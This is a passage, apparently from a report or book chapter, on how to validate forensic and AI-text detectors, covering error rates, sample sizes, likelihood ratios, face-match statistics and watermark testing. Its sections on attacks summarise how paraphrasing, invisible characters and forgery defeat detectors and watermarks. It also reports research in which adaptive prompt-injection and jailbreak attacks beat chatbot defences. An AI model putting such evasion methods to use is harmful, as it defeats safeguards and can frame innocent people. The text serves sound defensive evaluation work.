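The rates in the table are recalculated from the counts for specimens that came from different guns. Examiners could mark an inconclusive answer as leaning towards a match, towards an exclusion, or towards neither.

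| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| In the total, but not errors | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 26 of 2,835 (0.9%) |
| Left out altogether | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 26 of 1,401 (1.9%) |
| Errors if they lean towards a match | 288 of 2,842 (10%) | 203 of 2,835 (7%) |
| All errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 1,460 of 2,835 (51%) |

PCAST favours leaving inconclusive results out when calculating the false positive rate, because prosecutors normally use only conclusive results against a defendant. It gives the extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 comparisons. Reporting a 1% false positive rate would be misleading, since every conclusion the method reached was wrong.

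Other critics focus on the examiner's freedom to call a comparison inconclusive. *How to make better forensic decisions* treats this option as a pair of thresholds, where examiners give an answer only if a comparison falls clearly above the upper one or below the lower one. An examiner who sets the thresholds further apart makes fewer errors without being any better at telling bullets apart. *A call for open science in forensics* criticizes the study by Chumbley and colleagues on the same grounds.

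Defenders of inconclusive answers reply that an examiner can be right to give one when a bullet is damaged. *Blind testing in firearms* compares this to a toxicology test, where the laboratory can't say whether a drug is present below the detection limit. In *Reply to Kukucka*, part of a dispute over handwriting evidence, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) point out that they count inconclusive answers as neither errors nor correct answers.

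The last row of the table seems a bad measure of false accusations, because an inconclusive answer doesn't accuse anyone. The choice between the first two rows is harder. The useful figure for a court is the likelihood ratio. Examiners declared a match for 76.6% of bullets from the same gun and 0.70% of bullets from different guns, which gives a ratio of about 109. Leaving out inconclusive answers changes the rates to 96.3% and 2.0%, and the ratio to 47. The lower ratio understates the strength of the evidence from this study, because it leaves out how much more often examiners reached a conclusion when the bullets came from the same gun.

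But the ratio of 109 holds only if examiners are as cautious in real cases as they were in the study. Examiners who know they are being tested may answer "inconclusive" more readily than those whose colleagues are waiting for an answer. In the study, examiners gave 1,861 inconclusive answers about bullets from different guns. If 1% of those had been false matches instead, the number of false matches would have nearly doubled.

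An inconclusive answer is also mild evidence for the defence. Examiners gave one for 65% of bullets from different guns but only 20% of bullets from the same gun, so "I couldn't rule it out" should slightly reduce a jury's suspicion. A validation study should publish all the counts so that readers can do these calculations. For an AI detector, the counts should include how often it returns "uncertain" or declines to score short texts and poor recordings.

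### How many items a test needs

Suppose a detector flags innocent items at a true rate f. If the test items are independent, the chance that it flags none of n innocent items is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%, which is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A perfect score on 100 items shows only that the false positive rate is probably below 3%. Pangram flagged none of the NeurIPS chairs' ten lightly edited samples, a result compatible with a false positive rate as high as 26%.

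Any errors raise the number of items needed. The figures below are rounded.

| Rate to demonstrate | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.25% | 1,200 | 1,900 | 2,500 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 | 12,600 |

The middle row shows the highest false positive rate at which 95% of flags in the essay example would be correct, and the last row shows the highest rate for 99%. By the same calculation, Pangram's single false flag among 5,000 scientific abstracts supports a claim that its false positive rate for that kind of writing is below 0.1%.

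Even a good detector can easily fail a study of the minimum size. If its true false-flag rate is 0.1%, well below the 0.25% limit, there is still a 70% chance of at least one false flag in 1,200 items, and one is enough to fail. With 6,000 items, up to eight false flags would be allowed, and the same detector would have about an 85% chance of passing. Someone planning a study should choose the number of items beforehand, because a vendor that can keep adding items until the result looks good will eventually pass by chance.

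These numbers are also valid only if each item adds new information. Ten essays by one student provide less than ten times the information of one, because a style that triggers a false flag on one essay may trigger it on all of them. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items from each source and ρ measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose a vendor tests 1,200 essays, ten from each of 120 students, and ρ is 0.5. The study is then equivalent to one with about 218 independent essays. If the detector raised no false flags, the study would support an upper limit of about 1.4% on the false-flag rate, instead of 0.25%.

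The fingerprint studies have this problem too. The 2025 study collected 11,394 answers about pairs of prints from different people, but To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, note that the prints under examination came from only 23 people. There were 151 non-matching pairs, so each pair received about 75 answers on average. Such data tell us much more about how examiners differ than about how fingerprints vary. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) warns against simply dividing errors by answers when the answers depend on one another.

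Repeating a test on the same item helps even less with software. Asking 75 examiners about the same pair at least samples 75 people's judgment, but the same version of a detector will usually give an essay the same score every time.

### Track records and precedents

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that its error rate was 1 in 11 million. The unit had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. As PCAST points out, this assumes that every mistake was discovered.

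The company behind ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire, made a similar mistake. It advertised 97% accuracy, but it counted every alert as correct unless a police department reported an error. Officers who arrive at an empty street usually can't tell whether anyone fired a gun there, and they have little reason to file a correction.

Chicago's inspector general found that, of 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, about 9% led police to evidence of a gun crime. Researchers at the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation critical of the system, had found that 89% of police responses turned up no gun crime. Police records therefore come nowhere near confirming the 97%, though they don't show that 9 in 10 alerts were false, because a person can fire a gun and leave before police arrive. In a real validation study, testers would fire guns and set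 off fireworks and other bangs at known times and places, then count how many of each triggered an alert.

Vendors of text detectors can easily repeat the error. A university that flags 500 essays and receives 5 successful appeals has not shown that 99% of its flags are correct. Some innocent students will have accepted a penalty because they could not prove that they wrote their own essays.

Long acceptance by courts doesn't validate a method either, as New Jersey's Supreme Court recognised in June 2026 in the case of French Lee. After two burglaries at a restaurant in 2018, a database search suggested Lee as the source of five fingerprints, and an examiner agreed. Nothing else tied Lee to the crimes. Lee's lawyer challenged the method, citing the 2009 and 2016 reports. The trial judge admitted the evidence without a hearing, partly because New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprints for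 over a century, and Lee received a six-year sentence.

The Supreme Court held unanimously that the judge should have examined the method's reliability first. Chief Justice Rabner noted that the four federal appeal rulings the prosecution cited all came before the 2016 report, so those judges could not have considered the error rates it publicised. The court ordered a full hearing with expert witnesses, at which the state must show that the method is reliable. The Supreme Court of New Jersey (2026) recalled a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to conduct it between September 2026 and March 2027. Messano must decide whether the evidence is reliable enough to admit and, if so, what limits or jury instructions should accompany it.

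The order does not declare fingerprints unreliable. The court took no view on the outcome, left Lee's conviction in place for now and acknowledged that PCAST had found fingerprint analysis foundationally valid. It also criticised the lawyers for asking a judge to reject decades of practice without calling any witnesses. Still, a few years of commercial use shouldn't exempt an AI detector from a reliability hearing if a century of acceptance can't exempt fingerprints.

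### Testing an AI detector

A university validating a text detector needs honest essays like those its students write. Essays from before ChatGPT were almost certainly written by people, but student writing may have changed since then. Essays written under supervision are current, but they are usually shorter and less polished than coursework. It makes sense to use both and report the results separately. The study should also include work by students who used editing tools the rules allow. A validation study of face searches should likewise use grainy security footage rather than passport photographs.

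An acceptable average can hide a high false positive rate in one group. Suppose that 500 of the 9,500 honest essays in the example are by students writing in a second language, and that the detector flags 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It then falsely flags 50 essays in the first group and 45 in the second, so the overall false positive rate is still 1%. Suppose also that 5% of each group's essays are machine-written and that the detector catches 90% of them. Then only 32% of the flags on second-language students' essays are correct, compared with 90% of those on other students' essays.

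PCAST wanted separate false positive rates for major ethnic groups when the features being compared vary between groups, as they do in DNA. The sample sizes in the table above then apply to each group, so demonstrating a false positive rate of 0.25% for each of four groups takes at least 4,800 innocent items. Differences between groups may also depend on the quality of the items. Singh and Devi cite an experiment in which leading face-recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned people when the pictures were degraded. A test that used only sharp photographs could miss this difference.

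The developer must not have used the test items to train the detector, because software can do very well on examples it was trained on. Removing exact copies isn't enough. If half of a student's essays are in the training data and half are in the test, the detector may have learned that student's style. The data should therefore be split by writer, speaker or camera. Whoever sets the threshold also needs to use items that aren't in the test. If the threshold is chosen so that 1% of a set of human-written essays score above it, the false positive rate on that set will be 1%, but it may be higher on other essays. It is safest for an independent tester to keep the test items private.

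The tester must use the same version and settings that the institution will use. When the NeurIPS chairs changed only the size of the text window, the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell by over two-thirds. A certificate therefore needs to include the version, window and threshold, as well as the product name, to identify the detector that passed. Singh and Devi mention official American advice to treat forensic algorithms as instruments and preserve records of their calibration, software version and activity. If people review the flags before the institution acts on them, a second test should measure the errors of the software and the reviewers together.

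The tester should retest the detector after every update. Running the old items through both versions and examining every item whose result changes quickly reveals new false flags. But a vendor that sees the results may gradually tune its product to those items, so some should be new each time. Detection can also get worse without an update, as when one new language model cut a detection rate from above 99% to 3.8%. The tester therefore needs new machine-written items after each major model release, as well as separate tests for attempts to evade or abuse the detector.

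## Measuring error rates under attack

The error rates from a validation study should hold for new items that resemble the ones tested, but someone trying to beat the detector looks for items unlike the ones tested.

Suppose the essay detector catches 90% of machine-written essays. A student who submits one without checking it first has a 10% chance of getting through. A student who can run drafts through the detector needs only one that passes. If that student tests 20 variants and the detector's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

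1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If a detector catches 90% of machine-written essays and its errors are independent, someone who tries seven variants of an essay has a better-than-even chance of getting at least one past it. Under the same assumption, a detector that catches 99% would still pass at least one of 20 variants 18% of the time.

Variants of one essay are not fully independent. If text on a particular topic is easy to detect, the detector may catch all 20 variants. But a student who sees a score after each attempt can use it to improve the next one, and may evade detection much more often than chance would predict. The average detection rate is 90% in all these cases, so it is a poor guide to how well the detector will work against someone who is trying to evade it.

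### How evasion weakens other people's flags

Evasion also makes a flag weaker evidence against students who did not evade the detector. The table shows how much weaker in the essay example, with the false positive rate still at 1%.

| Detection rate | Machine-written essays flagged | Human-written essays flagged | Share of correct flags | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 450 | 95 | 83% | 90 |
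| 50% | 250 | 95 | 72% | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 95 | 34% | 10 |

In the last row, about two-thirds of the flagged students are innocent, although the detector treats honest essays exactly as it did before.

The detection rate can fall from 90% to 50% even if only half of the cheating students try to evade the detector. Suppose 500 students cheat and half of them disguise their essays. If the detector catches 90% of the undisguised essays and 10% of the disguised ones, it catches 225 students who didn't disguise their essays and 25 who did. A university that judged the detector by the cases it went on to prove might think it was working well, because 90% of those cases would involve undisguised essays.

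A drop in the number of flags is some warning that a larger share of them are false. If the false positive rate is 1%, between 95 and 100 of the flags on these 10,000 essays will be false, whatever the cheats do. A university that expected 545 flags and got 145 can infer that only about a third are correct, even if it doesn't know whether students are evading the detector or have mostly stopped cheating. This inference holds only if the false positive rate stays at 1%, and an attacker may be able to change that rate too.

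### Describing the attacker

An error rate under attack means little unless the tester specifies the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities, knowledge and the stage at which they act. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to submit items and see results, and a "gray-box" attacker is somewhere in between. Some attackers tamper with the data a system learns from, which the taxonomy calls poisoning. Evasion happens later, when the system is in use.

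For a detector whose output may count against someone, a tester needs to settle at least five things.

| Property | Choices in the essay example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Getting a machine-written essay past the detector, or getting a classmate's honest essay flagged |
| Knowledge | The detector's name, a published description of how it works, or a full copy |
| Access | No results, a yes or no for each draft, or a score for each draft |
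| Number of tries | One, 20 or thousands before the submission that counts |
| Budget | Time, money, and how much worse the essay may become |

The attacker's goal matters because evasion and framing affect different error rates. Shill and Nandi altered human and machine texts in the same ways, keeping the threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. These are their results for Binoculars, a detector that compares two language models' predictions, along with likelihood ratios calculated from those results.

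| Alteration to both kinds of text | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1% | 74 |
| Paraphrase by software | 68% | 14% | 5 |
| Synonym swaps | 30% | At most 0.3% | At least 100 |
| Invisible characters | 80% | 62% | 1.3 |

Invisible characters make a flag almost worthless, but if the testers had altered only the machine texts, the characters would have seemed to help the detector, because it caught 80% of those texts instead of 74%. The paraphrase result is probably more worrying in practice, since honest writers also use rewriting and grammar tools. Swapping synonyms works well for evading this detector but is unlikely to get someone else's honest writing flagged. If only cheats swap synonyms, the false positive rate stays at 1% and the ratio falls to 30.

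Some of these attacks are easy to undo. When Shill and Nandi stripped out the invisible characters before scoring, one detector's false positive rate fell from 98.5% back to 1%. Cleaning could not reverse the synonym swaps. Shill and Nandi also found that a more accurate detector can be easier to abuse. Giving one detector a stronger pair of language models improved its results on clean text, but the share of human texts it flagged after someone added invisible characters rose from 2% to 99.9%.

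Vendors can limit an attacker's knowledge and access by keeping a detector private, though this may not help much. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) describes software that uses one detector to guide how it rewrites text. The rewritten text also evaded all the other detectors in the test (eight in total) more often. An attacker can therefore use a public detector to refine text before submitting it to a private one.

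Whether a test reveals a weakness can depend on how many attacks it includes. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers a related problem, how to stop users from tricking a chatbot into revealing secrets. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgment held for 247 to 277 rounds of attack and then collapsed. A test that stopped after 200 rounds would have given them a perfect score. By contrast, a filter on the chatbot's output let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Even so, the confidence bounds of an ordinary validation study don't extend to a new kind of attacker, because future attackers aren't a random sample of past ones.

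An attacker's budget includes how much damage to the item they will accept. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used software to paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words) up to five times. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Human raters gave about 89% of the rewritten passages high marks for grammar or text quality, but only about 70% for preserving the content. A student writing about a difficult argument might mind that loss more than a spammer would. It is also hard to judge an attacker's budget from one person's means, because a company can develop an attack once and sell it cheaply to thousands of students.

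### Testing against someone who adapts

Researchers learned how to test systems under attack mainly from adversarial examples, which are inputs, often pictures, altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. For years, researchers published defences that others soon broke. The usual mistake was to test a new defence against old attacks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker must be allowed to adapt the attack to the new version. A vendor that patches its detector after a failed test therefore needs to test it against a new adaptive attack, not only the old one.

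The same paper recommends scoring each item by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two ways of rewriting essays each get half of them past a detector. An attacker who can use both will succeed half the time if they work on the same essays, and every time if they work on different ones. A report that gave the two success rates separately would show 50% for each method in either case.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that an attack that ignores the defence is useful only as a sanity check. An adaptive attack, designed around the defence, should almost always do much better. If it doesn't, the likely reason is a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Someone reading a vendor's test therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the detector survived an incompetent attack or an expert one.

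Recent work on chatbots also shows that defences fail far more often when attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against people who try to make a chatbot produce harmful material or obey instructions hidden in a document. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks that Nasr and colleagues adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In one benchmark, ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt. None of these defences was a detector of the kind that universities or courts use, so the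 90% figure doesn't apply to those detectors, but tests that use only ready-made attacks probably understate their error rates too.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, rather than how much effort it would take to beat. A university also needs to know the effort required, because a detector that fails only after a week of expert work may be good enough for first-year essays but inadequate against a state that fakes recordings.

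One way to keep attackers adapting is to run a contest. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with several rounds, in which some teams built systems to write summaries that would pass as human and others built detectors to catch them. Some generators fooled most detectors, and some detectors caught the output of almost every generator. The detectors improved from round to round, but part of the improvement may have come from weaker teams dropping out, since only six of the eleven original detector teams took part in the third round. The pilot left out text that people and machines had written together.

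In NIST's 2026 text challenge, one condition for beating a detector is that the generator must push the detector's AUROC to 0.5 or below. The AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This is a demanding standard for the attacker, because a cheat only needs to score below the detector's threshold, which can happen while the AUROC is still well above 0.5.

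### How much text alone can reveal

Attackers can exploit a detector's mistakes, but they can also try to make machine writing so like human writing that no detector could do well. Sadasivan and colleagues put a limit on the best possible detector using TV, the total variation distance between human and machine texts:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The bound holds because, at any threshold, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. On a graph of detection rate against false positive rate, the best possible curve therefore starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The right-hand side of the formula is the area under that curve.

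If TV is 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even an ideal detector would rank about a third of human–machine pairs in the wrong order. If TV is 0.5, the bound is 0.875.

A detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. To catch 90% of machine-written essays at a 1% false positive rate, it needs a TV of at least 0.89. If TV is 0.5, it can catch at most 51%, and if TV is 0.2, at most 21%, which would limit the likelihood ratio of a flag to 21. AUROC can hide a drop in detection at low false positive rates because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones no university would accept. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased the machine texts, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 while its detection rate at the 1% threshold fell.

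Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as language models improve. Their theorem does not prove this, and their evidence comes from an artificial language and versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They could not measure TV directly on real text because there are too many possible texts, so they sorted words into five groups and compared the patterns of groups. This is fairly weak evidence about modern chatbots. A chatbot could become much more capable and still have a recognisable style, and commercial detectors have kept up with most new models. The theorem is more worrying when someone deliberately trains a model to imitate human writers.

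The main reply, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), is that small differences add up. The paper proves that if the two distributions differ at all, the TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. Suppose 60% of machine-written sentences and 40% of human-written ones have some feature. TV is 0.2 for one sentence, about 0.69 for 25 independent sentences, and about 0.96 for 101, which raises the bound on the AUROC from 0.68 to above 0.99. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) accepts that longer texts and larger samples make detection much easier, but notes that paraphrasing can still make it hard.

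The reply seems right about large collections of text. A platform looking for a network of automated accounts may have thousands of posts to examine, but a lecturer usually has one essay. Its sentences are not independent, and the student may have written half of those sentences. More writing also doesn't help an honest student whose style happens to resemble a chatbot's. If the detector compares that student with an average human writer, ten essays will make the wrong answer look more certain. The lecturer would need to compare the new essay with work the student is known to have written.

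### Three watermarks and the Daubert factors

A watermark avoids the limit by deliberately making machine text different from human text. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then nudges the language model towards the green ones. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can check whether the text contains more green words than expected by chance.

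*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) evaluates whether such a result would be good enough for a court, using the Daubert factors that American federal judges consider when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. The factors are whether a method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use and whether scientists generally accept it.

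Tamim and Khan tested three watermarks. KGW chooses a new green list for each word based on the previous word. Unigram keeps one green list throughout, which should make it harder to disrupt by editing. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, chooses words through a kind of tournament between candidates. They used an open-source version because, as *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains, Google's own system gives outsiders a yes or no without a score.

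For each watermark, they generated 30 texts of 50 tokens from 15 prompts. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then paraphrased each text up to 15 times. They threw out any paraphrase that strayed too far from the original meaning, changed too little of the wording or differed too much in length. That left 846 paraphrases. To estimate false positives, they ran the detectors on paraphrases of human-written text.

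| | KGW | Unigram | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked texts missed before any attack | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Valid paraphrases | 304 | 306 | 236 |
| Watermark lost, where the original was detected | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |
| Unwatermarked texts flagged | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |
| Forensic readiness score, out of 60 | 37 | 40 | 35 |

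The detectors missed most watermarks even before any attack, and paraphrasing removed nearly all the rest. SynthID-Text classed all 24 of the watermarked texts it missed as "uncertain", and its false positives included a sentence that people use to practise typing. Moving its threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of its verdicts.

Tamim and Khan judged that all three watermarks met the Daubert factors on testability and peer review, failed those on error rates and standards, and partly met the one on general acceptance. They also scored each method from 0 to 5 on 12 criteria, including robustness, documentation and ease of access. To count as conditionally ready for forensic use, a method needed 40 points and had to pass three further checks. Unigram scored exactly 40 and passed all three checks, even though it missed 83% of its own watermarks and lost every one it had found.

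Tamim and Khan rightly present this as a warning about scorecards. When a scorecard adds up points, a detector that doesn't work can still score well if its paperwork is good. One of the three checks required error rates to be known, but not to be low. A useful scorecard would set a separate maximum for each error rate.

Tamim and Khan's result of 100 removals out of 100 is weaker evidence than it looks. The paraphrases came from only nine texts, the 41 from five and the 59 from six, and if one paraphrase of a text loses the watermark, others of the same text probably will too. If each text is counted once, five losses out of five are compatible with a watermark that survives up to 45% of the time. The texts were also very short, the models were small, and paraphrase was the only attack. Tamim and Khan ran the experiment twice, but with the same random seed, so the second run showed only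 that the software was repeatable.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) got far better results on unaltered text in *Watermark under Fire*. They built a testing platform, WaterPark, and fixed the false positive rate at 1%. These are the detection rates from their main experiment, in which a 14-billion-parameter language model wrote conclusions for academic papers.

| | Unaltered | Moderate paraphrase | Translated to French and back |
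|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 99.3% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Unigram | 99.3% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 49.8% | 23.2% |

The difference for KGW and Unigram probably has a lot to do with text length and the detection threshold. Tamim and Khan flagged a text only if it had at least four standard deviations more green tokens than expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, a 50-token text needs about 40 green tokens (80%) instead of the expected 25, while a 200-token text needs only about 64%. This threshold would flag unwatermarked text roughly once in 30,000 times, which is much stricter than a 1% false positive rate. The high miss rates therefore seem to reflect short texts and a strict threshold more than watermarks in general.

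In both studies, rewriting made watermarks much harder to detect. When Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to paraphrase texts whose watermarks they had detected, one round cut detection below 30% for every method, including Unigram. They noted that this might break their assumption that the attacker has a weaker language model than the one that produced the text. That assumption was reasonable for comparing watermarks in 2024, but a student can easily use a second chatbot to disguise an essay. They also tested an attacker who could not consult the watermark's detector but trained a substitute and practised on that. Detection of most watermarks fell below 10%.

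Newer designs may do better. *RMCW* (2026) reports a watermark that, at a 1% false positive rate, was detected in 99.8% of unaltered texts, 98.1% after deletions and 86.6% after synonym swaps. With another language model, the rates were 87.1%, 83.6% and 81.4%. But deletions and synonym swaps are fixed edits, so these tests don't measure how well the watermark would hold up against someone who adapted to it. NIST's taxonomy concludes that no watermark works against every attack.

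In court, showing that a detector doesn't flag a paraphrase of a text doesn't show that the original had no watermark. Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer who uses such a paraphrase to defeat the prosecution's evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the likelihood ratio of a flag on the original text. This is the rate at which the detector flags watermarked texts divided by the rate at which it flags other texts. The KGW detector flagged 30% of watermarked texts and, at the top of the confidence interval, 1.6% of the others, a ratio of about 19. For SynthID-Text, the rates were 20% and 5.4%, a ratio of less than 4. False positives are therefore a bigger problem for that version of SynthID-Text than the ease of removing its watermark.

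### Forged watermarks

An attacker may also forge a watermark in text written by a person. Sadasivan and colleagues queried a watermarked language model a million times and worked out which words it favoured after each of 181 common English words. With that list, a person could write text that the detector took for the model's. The detector's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 1.3%, which means it almost always scored the forged human text higher than text the model had produced. Once attackers have learned the pattern, they can forge as many texts as they like.

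An attacker may first need to know that a watermark is there. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) shows that an attacker can detect SynthID-Text by querying a model and analysing its answers, at least on an open model where the researchers had added the watermark themselves.

Other detectors keep a database of everything a chatbot has written and look for close matches. These are even easier to use against innocent people. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of a teacher who has the chatbot paraphrase a student's essay. The paraphrase goes into the database, and the detector then flags the original. This attack worked every time in their experiment. The teacher would need no technical skill, and the student would have no obvious way to show how the match arose unless the database recorded when each text was added and who had requested it.

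Even a genuine watermark doesn't always show that the watermarked model wrote the text. Tamim and Khan point to research in which a model trained on a watermarked model's output inherited traces of its watermark. A positive result could therefore come from the watermarked model, from another model trained on its output, or from a forger. A likelihood ratio that ignores the last two possibilities will be too high.

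### What a robustness report should contain

A robustness report should start with the five properties of each attacker tested and name the people who played the attacker. Their skill matters because a detector can pass the test just because the attack was weak. For each attacker, the report should give how many guilty items the detector missed and how many innocent items it flagged after both kinds were altered. It should count an item as having evaded the detector if any attack on it worked, and show how the success rate rose with the number of tries.

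A report should break down its results by text length and by the model that produced the text, because averages can hide large differences. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, RADAR, another detector, caught 74% of the machine-written ones instead of 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the human-written ones. Binoculars separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly but did worse than guessing on text from one older model. The report should also give the detector's version and threshold, any cleaning of the text before scoring, and the date of the last adaptive attack.

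The Daubert factor seems to require a "known" error rate, and a rate that depends on the attacker may not qualify. Tamim and Khan think the rates they measured don't. Anyone can measure them in an experiment, but they change so much with the attack and the settings that an expert couldn't apply them to a particular case.

That seems too strict as a general rule. Every forensic error rate depends on conditions, such as how smudged a fingerprint is, so an expert can use a study whose conditions match the case. An expert could likewise say that a detector caught 90% of unaltered AI-written essays, 50% after paraphrasing and 10% when the attacker had unlimited tries, and that it flagged 1% of honest essays throughout. Nobody can know the worst rate over all possible attacks, including those not yet invented. NIST's taxonomy makes the more modest claim that adversarial testing can close off many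 attacks and make the rest take more effort.

Not knowing the attacker is also a smaller problem for evasion than for framing. If the worst plausible evader cuts the detection rate to 10% and the false positive rate is still 1%, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 10, which an expert can cautiously use. But if someone may have altered an innocent person's essay to trigger the detector, the false positive rate for that essay could be close to 100%, and the likelihood ratio could be 1 or lower. The party relying on the flag then needs evidence from outside the detector that nobody tampered with the essay, such as an original copy, a version history or a record of who could open the file.

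## Stating the result: scores, probabilities and the 93% face match

Even a well-tested detector can mislead people if someone reports its result badly. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for Robert Dillon, a sheriff's sergeant in Florida told another police force that a face search had found "a 93% match" to Dillon. An officer copied the figure into an arrest warrant application. A judge could easily have read it as a 93% chance that Dillon was the man on the security footage, which isn't what such a score measures.

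### From a score to a likelihood ratio

Face-recognition software turns each face into a string of numbers called a template, and its score measures how close two templates are. Some systems score from 0 to 100 and others from 0 to 1,000. On one system, two strangers who look alike might often score 93, while on another, even two photographs of the same person might rarely score that high. The score is informative only if someone has tested the same software on pairs of photographs already known to show the same person or different people.

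Calibration means using such known items to work out how strong each score is as evidence. Suppose a validation study of the essay detector, which flags scores of 80 or more, produced the first two columns of figures below. The last two columns show the probability that an essay with a given score is machine-written, at two base rates.

| Score | Machine-written essays | Human-written essays | Likelihood ratio | If 5% are machine-written | If 20% are |
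|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 4% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 50–79 | 6% | 4% | 1.5 | 7% | 27% |
| 80–94 | 20% | 0.8% | 25 | 57% | 86% |
| 95–100 | 70% | 0.2% | 350 | 95% | 99% |

If 20% of essays are machine-written, an essay that scores 85 has an 86% chance of being one of them, so the score looks like a probability. If only 5% are machine-written, the same score corresponds to a 57% chance. A vendor can truthfully call its scores calibrated because they matched the true proportions in its test data, but the scores can still be badly wrong at a university where fewer students cheat.

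An expert can avoid this problem by reporting the likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the base rate, and leaving the fact-finder to combine it with the other evidence. The table also shows that reporting only that a text was flagged omits how strong the flag was. The detector's overall ratio of 90 is an average of weak flags, with a ratio of 25, and strong ones, with a ratio of 350.

High ratios often depend on very few errors. If the study used 1,000 human-written essays, only two scored 95 or more. The true rate of such scores among human-written essays could plausibly be as high as 0.63%, which would reduce the ratio from 350 to about 110. A cautious expert would report the lower ratio, or both.

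### One in a million, a million times

If software wrongly matches two different people with probability f, searching a database of N people other than the culprit should produce about N × f false candidates. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of a million faces would produce an average of one false candidate, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Florida's police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, so the same rate would produce about 38 false matches per search, though some would be different images of the same person.

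Running more searches produces more false matches, just as enlarging the database does. If a casino compares 10,000 visitors a day with a list of 1,000 banned people, it makes 10 million comparisons and gets about ten false alerts a day.

Suppose police search a database of a million people, and there is a 50% chance that the culprit is in it. Before the search, the odds that any particular person in the database is the culprit are about 1 to 2 million. If the software finds a culprit who is in the database 90% of the time, a match has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by one in a million, or 900,000. The odds after a match are therefore

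1/2,000,000 × 900,000 = 0.45,

which is a probability of 31%. Counting gives the same answer, since 100 such searches would produce about 45 correct candidates and 100 false ones. If a search returned only one candidate, the probability would be somewhat higher, at about 45%.

A prosecutor might instead argue that the software matches an innocent person only once in a million times, so the chance that this defendant is innocent is one in a million. This argument, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of a match if the person is innocent with the probability that the person is innocent given a match. The defence can make the opposite mistake by calling the match worthless because it probably fits someone else too. The search has still raised the probability that the defendant is the culprit from one in 2 million to nearly one in three, which makes the match an excellent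 lead but far too weak to justify an arrest.

Many police searches don't have a threshold. In its face-recognition tests, NIST distinguishes "identification", where the software returns only candidates above a threshold, from "investigation", where the threshold is zero and the software returns the most similar faces however weak the match. If the culprit isn't in the database, an investigative search still returns a list of innocent people.

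### Mugshots and photographs of a screen

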